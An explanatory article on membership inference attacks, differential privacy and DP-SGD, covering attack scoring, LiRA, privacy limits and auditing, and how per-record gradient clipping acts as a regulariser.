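# Can the regularising effect of differentially private training reduce membership inference without hurting accuracy?

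## Membership inference, differential privacy and how DP-SGD works

A machine learning model learns general patterns from its training data, and usually also details of particular records. In a membership inference attack, someone with a record and access to the finished model exploits those details to guess whether the record was in the training data. Differentially private training is the best-known defence. It caps how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise, which provably limits how well any attack can do.

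Adding enough noise for a strong privacy guarantee tends to make the model less accurate, sometimes so much that nobody would use it. Many developers therefore train with far less noise. The guarantee then rules out almost nothing, yet known attacks often do badly anyway. One explanation is that private training acts as a regulariser, meaning it discourages the model from fitting the particulars of its training data. If so, a small amount of noise might give much of the protection while preserving accuracy.

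### Why membership can be a secret

In the standard example, a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease to work out the right dose of a medicine. An attacker who already has someone's clinical record and finds out that the hospital trained on it learns that this person has the disease, even if the model never outputs anything about them.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this example when they applied the attack to machine learning. They also tested it on real hospital discharge records from Texas, where it guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Hospitals are also a difficult case because they often have few patients to train on, and models memorise small datasets more, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous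 Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions and that developers may be giving up accuracy for little benefit. They point out that most experiments use harmless public data, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, where membership reveals nothing sensitive. They also argue that an attacker can only deduce a person's unknown attributes with certainty if the training data covers the whole population, in which case membership is already known. This argument is mainly about deducing other facts from membership, so it has less force where membership is itself the secret, as with an addiction programme or a model built only from HIV patients. They accept that revealing membership can violate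 privacy in such settings.

### How to score an attack

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) describe membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model on records drawn from a population, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or draw a fresh one from the population (a non-member). The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member.

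Two rates describe how well the attacker does over many rounds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Membership advantage is the difference:

advantage = TPR − FPR

An attacker who flags 60 of 100 members and 40 of 100 non-members has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker who labels everyone a member has an advantage of 0, because the true and false positive rates are both 1. A perfect attack has an advantage of 1. When there are equal numbers of members and non-members, advantage equals twice the attacker's accuracy, minus one, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

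Both are averages, which can hide the people who are most at risk. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a particular 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first can do real harm. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. A common choice is TPR at 0.1% FPR, which is the share of members an attacker identifies while wrongly labelling at most one in a thousand non-members as members. Random guessing gives a TPR of 0.1% at this FPR.

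### The loss threshold attack

A model's loss on a record measures how wrong its prediction is. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If p is 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and if p is 0.5 it is about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so members tend to end up with lower losses than non-members.

The attack of Yeom and colleagues uses this directly. The attacker queries the model once with the record, calculates the loss from the correct label, and concludes that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold to the model's average training loss, which developers often publish.

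The attack works surprisingly well given how little compute it takes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it identified over 99% of members, and 69.4% of the records it flagged were members. That share was 87.4% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 50.5%, hardly better than chance.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less alarming than it looks. With equal numbers of members and non-members, catching nearly all members at 69.4% precision means that the attack also flagged about 44% of the non-members. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran the attack on a better CIFAR-10 model. Only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest loss were members, although the attack should be most reliable there. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.0% of members. Some photographs are easy to classify, so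 a good model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. A low loss is therefore very weak evidence that a record is a member, though a high loss is good evidence that it is not.

### LiRA and its shadow models

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, deals with easy and hard records by judging each one against its own history. It relies on shadow models, an idea from Shokri and colleagues. These are models that the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker chose their training data, so the attacker knows exactly which records are members of each. For a given record, the attack goes like this:

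1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models, half of them with the record included and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct class, and converts it to the score log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the "in" models and another to the scores from the "out" models.
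4. The attacker queries the target model, computes the same score, and divides its likelihood under the "in" curve by its likelihood under the "out" curve.
5. If this ratio is above a threshold, the attacker says "member". Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate.

An unusual photograph might score around 6 when a model has trained on it and around 2 when it has not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 5 from the target model is then about 55 times as likely under the "in" curve as under the "out" curve, so the attacker can be confident that the model trained on the photograph. An easy photograph might score 6 either way, in which case the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing from the score.

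On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4% of members at 0.1% FPR. The attack takes a lot of compute, but the same shadow models work for every record, and a CIFAR model took only six minutes to train. An offline version trains only "out" models, before the attacker knows which records to test, and then checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high. It found 7.1% of members.

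How much should one trust an accusation from this attack? That depends on how common members are among the records under test. If a share π of them are members, the chance that a flagged record really is one is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

With a true positive rate of 8.4% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of flagged records are members when half the records are members, 90% when one in ten is, and 46% when one in a hundred is. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) emphasise this dependence in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They also found that LiRA is considerably weaker when the developer takes ordinary precautions against overfitting, and that at very low false positive rates the set of records it flags changes a lot from one run to another. They still treat it as the strongest attack of its kind when the attacker can train enough shadow models,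 so it is the sensible benchmark for a defence. A defence tested only against the loss threshold attack may look better than it is.

### Overfitting and regularisation

A model overfits when it does clearly better on its training data than on new data from the same source. The difference is called the train-test gap. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified essentially all its training photographs correctly and 92% of new ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap can also be measured in loss. Jebreel and Sánchez note that a model with a small accuracy gap can still have a much lower loss on its training records than on new ones, and an attacker can use that difference.

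Regularisers are meant to shrink the gap. The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared model weights, times a constant, to the loss, which encourages small weights. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data starts to get worse. Developers use all of these to get better predictions on new data, and any privacy is a side benefit. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, call such methods practical defences, in contrast to certified defences such as differential privacy, which come with a proof.

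### Differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, for ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and for ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The δ is a small allowance for cases where the factor fails, and it should be less than one divided by the number of records. (Some authors let the datasets differ by swapping a record and others by adding or removing one. This affects the exact value of ε, so comparisons between papers need some care.)

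The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset, and no processing of the finished model can undo it. But it limits attacks meaningfully only when ε is small. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate that with δ = 0, no attack can be right more than 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 7 the limit is above 99.9%. A guarantee that allows an almost perfect attack is called vacuous.

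### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network. At each step it takes a small random batch of records and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD is the private version. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, built on earlier proposals to give it the form that most later work uses. One step runs as follows:

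1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training records enters with probability q = L/N, independently of the others, so the batch holds L records on average.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C, the clipping norm. A gradient g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
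4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L to get a noisy average.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Suppose C is 1 and three records have gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 8. Clipping leaves the first two unchanged and shortens the third to 1. Without clipping, the third record could have dominated the step. Now let σ be 1 and L be 250. After division by L, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.004, which is also the furthest any single record can move the average.

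Clipping has to come before the noise, because noise can only hide a contribution whose maximum size is known. It also has to act on each record's gradient separately. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, which doesn't limit how much one record contributes.

### What the privacy accountant does

Every step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and training takes thousands of steps. The privacy accountant is the calculation that adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. It takes the sampling probability q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps and a chosen δ, and returns ε. The clipping norm C does not affect ε, because the noise is scaled in proportion to C.

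Accountants differ in how tightly they bound the privacy loss. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues report that the best general formula available at the time gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. An accountant's ε is an upper limit on the leakage, so a large value can mean that the model leaks a lot or that the bound is loose.

An auditor attacks the model and uses the attack's success to prove a lower bound on ε. Audits often use canaries, which are records planted in the training data to measure worst-case leakage. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, train once, and count how many of the coin flips they can guess correctly. For one CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of at most 4, they showed that ε was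 at least 1.8, using access to the parameters at every training step.

### Protection by proof and protection by what the model learns

DP-SGD can stop a membership inference attack in two ways. The first is its guarantee, which follows from q, σ, δ and the number of steps, and holds for any dataset, any record and any attack, known or not. The second is its regularising effect. Clipping limits the influence of unusual records and noise obscures fine detail, so the model may learn less about individual records and treat members and non-members more alike. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that as ε falls, the losses of the two groups move closer together until an attacker cannot separate them. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, applied the same idea to accuracy and tested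 DP-SGD as a cure for overfitting. A model can overfit by learning too much from individual records, which differential privacy is designed to limit.

DP-SGD can have a regularising effect without a privacy guarantee. With σ set to zero there is no guarantee, but clipping still changes what the model learns. An L2 penalty has no guarantee either and can still narrow the train-test gap. When ε is small, the guarantee and the regularising effect both limit leakage, so an experiment that finds none cannot separate their contributions. Results at a very large ε are more informative, because the guarantee is then too weak to explain much protection. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, cite earlier experiments in which even ε = 100 or ε = 1000 gave significant protection against existing attacks.

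Regularisation is not the only possible explanation for the protection seen in the experiments. Lowy and colleagues point out that real attackers know much less than the attacker in the definition of differential privacy, who has every record but one. They define a weaker guarantee for an attacker who only knows a pool from which the training data came, and show that a mechanism with ε = 7.5 can have an effective ε of 0.1 against such an attacker. They prove this for simpler private mechanisms and certain kinds of data, not for a whole run of DP-SGD, so it is unclear how much of the protection it explains.

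The protection also does not always appear. *Stolen Memories* (2019) describes an attack that uses the model's internals as well as its outputs. Its tests on models trained with DP-SGD suggested that differential privacy may only be effective when ε is small enough. A developer who relies on the regularising effect has no proof of protection, and has to attack the model to find out how much it leaks.

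## How the train-test gap helps the attacker, and what the privacy guarantee limits

Any model that does better on its training data than on new data leaks some information about which records it trained on. Yeom and colleagues worked out how much an attacker can gain from a gap of a given size, and how much a differential privacy guarantee limits that gain.

### The gap attack

Suppose the attacker has a record and knows its correct label. The attacker asks the model to classify the record, and says "member" if the model gets it right and "non-member" if it gets it wrong. The true positive rate of this attack is the share of training records that the model classifies correctly, which is its training accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of new records that it classifies correctly, which is its test accuracy. So

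advantage = TPR − FPR = training accuracy − test accuracy

Khalil and colleagues trained an undefended network on Purchase100, a set of customers' shopping records sorted into 100 classes. It classified 97.8% of its training records correctly and 87.5% of new ones, so the gap attack has an advantage of 0.102 against it. The attacker needs one query per record and no shadow models.

This advantage would be hard to use against any particular person, because the attack also labels 87.5% of non-members as members. When there are equal numbers of members and non-members, only 52.8% of those it labels as members actually are. But the attack uses only the predicted class, so a developer can't stop it by hiding the model's confidence. The best attack's advantage is therefore at least as large as the gap.

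Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for any loss between 0 and some maximum B. The attacker says "non-member" with probability equal to the record's loss divided by B. The average probability of this answer is (average test loss)/B for new records and (average training loss)/B for training records, so the attacker's advantage is the average test loss minus the average training loss, divided by B. The gap attack is the case where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. The usual classification loss, −log(p), has no maximum, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

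A larger train-test gap also helps the attacker when the model predicts a number, such as the dose of a medicine. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero, and the attacker knows the curve's width on training data and on new data. The attacker's best rule is then to guess "member" when the error is small enough. Yeom and colleagues' formula gives an advantage of about 0.05 when errors on new data are typically 10% larger than on training data, and 0.32 when they are twice as large.

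### What the loss adds

The gap attack treats a correct answer with a probability of 0.999 the same as one with a probability of 0.6, although the first is more likely to come from a training record. An attack that uses the loss can distinguish them.

Khalil and colleagues ran attacks that put a threshold on the loss, or on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. They report the advantage at the best threshold, which a real attacker would have to guess. On Purchase100 it was 0.139, compared with 0.102 for the gap attack. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 770,000 parameters had a gap of 12.1 points and an advantage of 0.221, and one with about 11 million parameters had a gap of 16.5 points and an advantage of 0.283. A larger gap went with more leakage, as expected, but the leakage was well above the minimum implied by the gap.

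### When accuracy and leakage both rise

Label smoothing is a common way to make a classifier less overconfident. It changes the training targets, for example by lowering the correct class's probability from 1 to 0.91 and raising that of each of nine other classes from 0 to 0.01. Khalil and colleagues tested it as a defence, and it made both of their models easier to attack.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Advantage |
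|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 97.8% | 87.5% | 10.2 | 0.139 |
| Purchase100, label smoothing | 99.2% | 88.5% | 10.6 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 99.97% | 87.9% | 12.1 | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.5% | 13.5 | 0.370 |

On Purchase100, label smoothing raised test accuracy by a point and hardly changed the gap, but the attacker's advantage rose from 0.139 to 0.164. On CIFAR-10, the advantage rose by 0.15 while the gap grew by only 1.5 points. Khalil and colleagues suggest that smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the predictions for training records. This is plausible because training pushes the outputs for members, but not for non-members, towards one particular set of probabilities.

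A regulariser can improve predictions on new data, narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, or make the model's outputs on members and non-members more alike. Only the last directly hinders membership inference, so showing that private training regularises does not by itself show that it protects people.

Yeom and colleagues show that a model with no train-test gap can still reveal which records it was trained on. In their construction, a dishonest developer uses a secret key to turn each real record into a made-up input and label, then trains the model on these pairs along with the real data. Anyone with the key can compute the made-up input for a person's record and check whether the model returns the matching label. On ordinary inputs the model behaves normally, with very little loss of accuracy. They built this into image classifiers and recovered membership almost perfectly.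 Honest training can also expose unusual records in a model that generalises well, although to a much smaller extent.

### The limit on any attack

The differential privacy guarantee covers all of these attacks, including the one with the secret key, because it makes no assumption about how the attacker decides whether a record was in the training data. A developer who trained with DP-SGD could not make the model reliably remember a made-up pair for every record. Deriving the limit on the attacker's advantage takes a few lines.

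Take a dataset D that contains the record, and a dataset D′ with another record in its place. Whatever the attack is, it says "member" for some possible models and "non-member" for the rest. Let S be the set of models for which it says "member". Then TPR is the probability that training on D gives a model in S, and FPR is the probability that training on D′ does. The definition of differential privacy gives

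TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds for the models outside S, and with D and D′ the other way round, so

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Add the two lines and write A for the advantage, TPR − FPR:

1 + A ≤ e^ε · (1 − A) + 2δ

and therefore

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved this limit in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020), first for an attacker who knows every record but one and then for the game of Yeom and colleagues. Yeom and colleagues' own earlier limit was e^ε − 1, which is uninformative for any ε over 0.69 because it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage. *That which we call private* (2019) tightened it to 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, Yeom and colleagues' limit is 1.72, the 2019 limit is 0.63, and the 2020 limit is 0.46.

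The first inequality also limits the TPR at any chosen FPR. For a negligible δ, the guarantee allows the following:

| ε | Largest advantage | Largest attack accuracy | Largest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The ε at which a privacy guarantee becomes vacuous depends on how the attack is measured. At ε = 4 the guarantee allows an attack that is right 98.2% of the time, but it still stops an attacker from finding more than 5.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 8.4% at that rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model of Carlini and colleagues. A moderate ε therefore protects the people most at risk better than average accuracy suggests. By ε = 8 both limits are vacuous. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*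 (2020) also notes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage, because the limit on it changes with the false positive rate.

The derivation swaps one record for another, but accountants for DP-SGD usually calculate ε for adding or removing a record. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so with δ = 0 the ε for a swap can be up to twice as large. A reader whose accountant gives ε = 4 may therefore need the table's row for ε = 8.

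### The limit on the gap

Differential privacy also limits the train-test gap itself. This is the formal version of the claim that private training prevents overfitting, and the proof works by replacing one record:

1. Draw a training set and one spare record from the same population. Train a model on the training set, and call it model 1.
2. Take one record, z, out of the training set, put the spare in its place, and train again. Call the result model 2.
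3. Model 1 trained on z, so its expected loss on z is the expected training loss.
4. Model 2 never saw z, which came from the same population as everything else. Its expected loss on z is therefore the expected test loss.
5. The two training sets differ in one record, so differential privacy applies. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the expected loss of model 2 on z is at most e^ε times that of model 1, plus δ.

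Step 5 holds because the definition limits the probability that the loss is above any given level, and averaging over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the expected loss. The result is

test loss ≤ e^ε · training loss + δ

Subtracting the training loss from both sides gives a gap of at most (e^ε − 1) · training loss + δ. The training loss is at most 1, so

gap ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

Yeom and colleagues used the same replacement to prove their limit on advantage, and *Privacy in Practice* (2022) extended the proof to cases where δ is above 0. The limit is about 10.5 points at ε = 0.1 and 65 points at ε = 0.5. It reaches 100 points, the largest possible advantage, at about ε = 0.69, so above that value it no longer restricts the attacker.

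The version that includes the training loss is stronger when the model fits its training data well. At ε = 1, a model that gets 2% of its training records wrong should get at most about 5.4% of new ones wrong on average. A better general limit comes from the gap attack, whose advantage equals the gap. The gap therefore can't exceed the limit on advantage from the last section, which is 46 points at ε = 1.

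Neither is much use at the values of ε that developers choose. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Khalil and colleagues had a gap of 12.1 points, and the guarantee only promises a smaller one if ε is below about 0.24. Yet the gaps of privately trained models are small at much larger values. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε:

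| ε | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Largest gap the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.9% | 32.8% | 0.1 | 76 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 59.3% | 2.0 | 96 |
| 6 | 70.1% | 66.9% | 3.2 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.0% | 69.6% | 4.4 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 76.2% | 71.2% | 5.0 | 99.99 |

The privacy guarantee can't explain gaps this small. They come from the regularising effect of clipping and noise on this network and these photographs. The drawback is that the gap in the table is smallest where the network has learned least, and a model that learned nothing would have no gap.

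### Records that resemble each other

All these limits assume that members and non-members come from the same population and that the records are independent of each other. Humphries and colleagues studied what happens when these assumptions fail. For example, if all the members are patients of one hospital and the non-members are patients of others, the model learns what that hospital's patients look like, and an attacker can guess that a similar patient was in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record affects what the model reveals, but the model can learn much the same thing from the other patients' records.

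Humphries and colleagues tested standard attacks on six real datasets. When they used a clustering algorithm to split the data so that members resembled each other, membership inference could be perfect even against private training. Attacks also improved when the training data over-represented one gender or level of education, and when all members came from one health region. Humphries and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean differential privacy is broken, because its guarantee doesn't cover what a group has in common. A small ε could still mislead a hospital, since its patients' records are related in this way.

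### Protection at an ε of 100 and more

As evidence of protection at ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments from *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019). Jayaraman and Evans trained classifiers on 10,000 records each from CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, with ε from 0.01 to 1,000, and attacked them with the methods of Shokri and colleagues and of Yeom and colleagues.

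The most striking results came from a neural network on CIFAR-100. Trained without privacy, it classified every training image correctly but only 16.8% of new ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the loss threshold attack identified 7,349 of the 10,000 members. With private training at ε = 100, the attack identified 205. The privacy guarantee can't explain this drop, because at ε = 100 it allows an essentially perfect attack.

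However, the private network lost 32% of the original's accuracy, which left it right about 11% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler model, lost no measurable accuracy at ε = 100, while the number of identified members fell from 704 to 456. Flagging 5% of records at random would catch about 500, so the attack was no better than guessing. But logistic regression was only 15.5% accurate and had overfitted much less to begin with, with a train-test gap of 7 points, so it had little accuracy to lose and little membership leakage to prevent.

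These results look stronger than they are, for two reasons. First, the attack was weak. At a false positive rate of 1% it found no members of the unprotected network's training set, because that network was extremely confident about many new images that it got wrong, so the attack's failure can't show that a defence works. Second, average advantage suggests less protection. At ε = 1,000 the loss threshold attack still had an advantage of 0.40 against the private network, though it identified only 269 members at the 5% rate. Jayaraman and Evans warned that "attacks only get better", and LiRA, a stronger attack, appeared two years later.

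The other reason is that ε = 100 meant very different amounts of noise depending on the accountant. Jayaraman and Evans compared four. The crudest adds up the ε of every training step, so it requires far more noise to reach the same total than the tightest, Rényi differential privacy. At a stated ε of 100, the network trained with the crudest method lost 91% of its accuracy and exposed no members at the 5% rate, while the one trained with the tightest lost 32% and exposed 205. Some of the protection at a huge ε therefore came from noise that a tighter accountant would have given a much smaller ε. The figure of 205 is fairer to quote because it comes from the tightest accounting they tested.

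As ε increased, the limit that Jayaraman and Evans plotted, e^ε − 1, rose above the range of their graphs before any attack had measurable success. They concluded that these methods were useful in practice because of their effect on realistic attackers, and that no setting gave their networks both acceptable accuracy and meaningful privacy.

### Why attacks fall short of the limit

Liu and colleagues argue that the limit is not too pessimistic, because an attacker as well informed as the definition assumes can get close to it. They say real attackers fall short because they know less. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) point out in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* that the definition lets the attacker choose the whole dataset. The attacker might then only have to tell whether the developer trained on nothing at all or on a single extreme record. In an ordinary membership inference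 attack, the developer's data comes from some population, and the attacker has seen none of it.

Leemann and colleagues prove that in this ordinary setting, even a step of SGD with no added noise gives some protection, because the attacker doesn't know which other records are in the batch, and their contributions help to hide the target's. Lowy and colleagues find that protection also depends on the dataset. In their simulations of a simple private calculation, the effective ε was much smaller than the official one when the records were all alike. It rose as the records became more spread out, because a varied dataset is more likely to contain an outlier that stands out in the result. If that carries over to neural networks, good average protection at a large ε is little evidence that unusual people are protected.

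Modi and colleagues used audits to study the question, and they list several reasons the proved ε could overstate the leakage. The accountant may lose some precision when converting between definitions of privacy. Its calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, but most developers publish only the final model. It also covers attackers who can choose a canary's gradient directly, whereas a real attacker could at most plant a photograph or a record.

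But these explanations are limited, because earlier audits had already come within about 30% of the proved ε for DP-SGD. The first let the auditor control the canary's gradient, but later ones needed only the final model, and one used only planted images. The accounting is therefore not very loose in general, and a developer can't assume that the true ε is small just because the proved one seems too high.

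With more ordinary canaries the difference is large. Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit, half with a canary and half without, at a proved ε of 10. One canary was a photograph altered slightly until the model misclassified it. Another was a normal training image with a random wrong label. The third (ClipBKD) was an artificial image that varies in the direction in which the real data varies least. Their audits measured these values of ε:

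| Canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with filter | MNIST | MNIST with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

The columns marked "with filter" show the paper's own defence. After each pass through the data, it drops the five records in every class whose gradients have the largest single component. By the end, it had dropped about 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 8% of MNIST, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The proved ε is still 10 because the filter scores each record using only that record and the model, which is already private. Two datasets that differ in one record therefore still differ in at most one after filtering, and the usual proof still applies.

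The filter made canaries nearly undetectable without changing the privacy guarantee. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that measured leakage can fall while the proved limit on leakage stays the same. Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations: either the filtered models really are more private than the proof can show, or the audits miss leakage that a better attack would find.

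Earlier defences give some reason to worry about blind spots. HAMP, for example, trains on softened labels and then replaces the model's confidence scores with scores from its outputs on random noise, so that an attacker learns only the predicted class. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on it that ignores confidence. The attack has the model classify 18 flipped and shifted copies of an image and counts the correct answers. It found 28.5% of mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they used their filter instead, without differential privacy, the same attack found 0.95%.

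Modi and colleagues then found an attack that defeats the filter. They planted two groups of canaries whose gradients point in opposite directions and cancel out. The audit measured an ε of 4.43 for all the canaries together under plain DP-SGD. The filter removed one group, which left the other exposed, and the measured ε rose to 27.26. This is consistent with the proved ε of 10, which covers one record, because there were 1,100 canaries. The attacker had to know the filter's settings and control the gradients directly, and planted inputs failed to produce the same effect. A developer who computes the gradients in-house and publishes only the final model can rule this attack out.

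## What clipping each record's gradient does

The privately trained networks of Modi and colleagues had small train-test gaps even at values of ε that guarantee almost no privacy, so clipping, noise or both must have acted as a regulariser. Several researchers have isolated the effect of clipping by running DP-SGD without noise, so that any protection comes from clipping alone.

### Why some gradients are long

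Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the negative log of the probability they give to the labelled class. With this loss, a record's gradient is the product of two parts. The first is how the model's raw outputs (logits) change with its parameters. The second is p − y, where p is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

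Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) used this formula in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* to explain how networks learn from data with some wrong labels. At first the model is unsure about everything, so p − y is about the same size for every record. Most labels are correct, so the average gradient points towards what the correctly labelled records have in common. Once the model has learned that, p − y is close to zero for those records, and the wrongly labelled ones dominate the gradient.

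Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the true class of a photograph a probability of 0.99. If the label is correct, p − y is (−0.01, 0.01), which has length 0.014. If the label is wrong, p − y is (0.99, −0.99), which has length 1.4, so this part of the gradient is 99 times as long.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. These images together contributed as much to the gradient as the other 90%, so a mislabelled image contributed about ten times as much, on average, as a correctly labelled one. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the two groups pushed the parameters in nearly opposite directions.

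An unusual record with a correct label can also have a long gradient, because the model keeps getting it wrong until it has fitted that record specifically. LiRA identifies these records most easily.

### What the cap changes

If 99 gradients in a batch of 100 records have length 1 and one has length 50, the longest gradient accounts for 50/149, or about 34%, of the summed length. Clipping to C = 1 shortens it to length 1 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, so its share falls to 1%.

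Clipping slows the memorisation of outliers. Suppose that to memorise an outlier, the model has to move a distance of 500 in a direction that only that record's gradient points in. This would take ten steps of length 50, but 500 steps if clipping limits each one to length 1. A record usually appears about once in each pass through the data, so 500 steps would take about 500 passes, and training may well end before then. Clipping doesn't shorten the gradients of typical records, which reinforce each other wherever the records have something in common.

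*Laplace Sample Information* (2025), which measures how much information each record contributes to training, reports that a tighter clipping cap on CIFAR-10 reduced both the average contribution and the differences between records. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) tested a related method that limits the most extreme values in a batch separately for each parameter. Stronger limits reduced overfitting but made the training data harder to fit, while weaker limits only slowed overfitting.

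Clipping limits an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. A mislabelled record whose gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C still contributes a gradient of length C every time it appears, for as long as the model disagrees with the label. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes an earlier result for linear models in which outliers still influence the gradient after clipping.

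A fixed cap also becomes less effective at limiting an outlier's influence as training goes on. Suppose that the 99 typical gradients in the example have shrunk to 0.01 because the model now fits those records well, while the outlier's is still 50. With C = 1, the outlier supplies 1/1.99 of the total length, or about 50%. It would supply 98% without clipping, and an equal share would be 1%.

### One record or the whole batch

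Ordinary training often clips the gradient of the whole batch, mainly to stop an occasional huge one from derailing it. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) gives formulas for this and for per-record clipping. If gᵢ is the gradient of record i and g is the gradient of the batch, they are:

- whole batch: g · min(1, C/‖g‖)
- each record: the sum over i of gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

Whole-batch clipping shrinks every record's contribution by the same factor, so the outlier in the example still supplies 34% of the total. If its gradient had length 5,000, it would supply 98%. The update can't be longer than C, but a single record can determine nearly all of it. Only per-record clipping limits how much one person's data can change the update. This may be one reason why ordinary gradient clipping does not make networks robust to wrong labels, as reported in earlier work cited in *Mitigating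 Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022).

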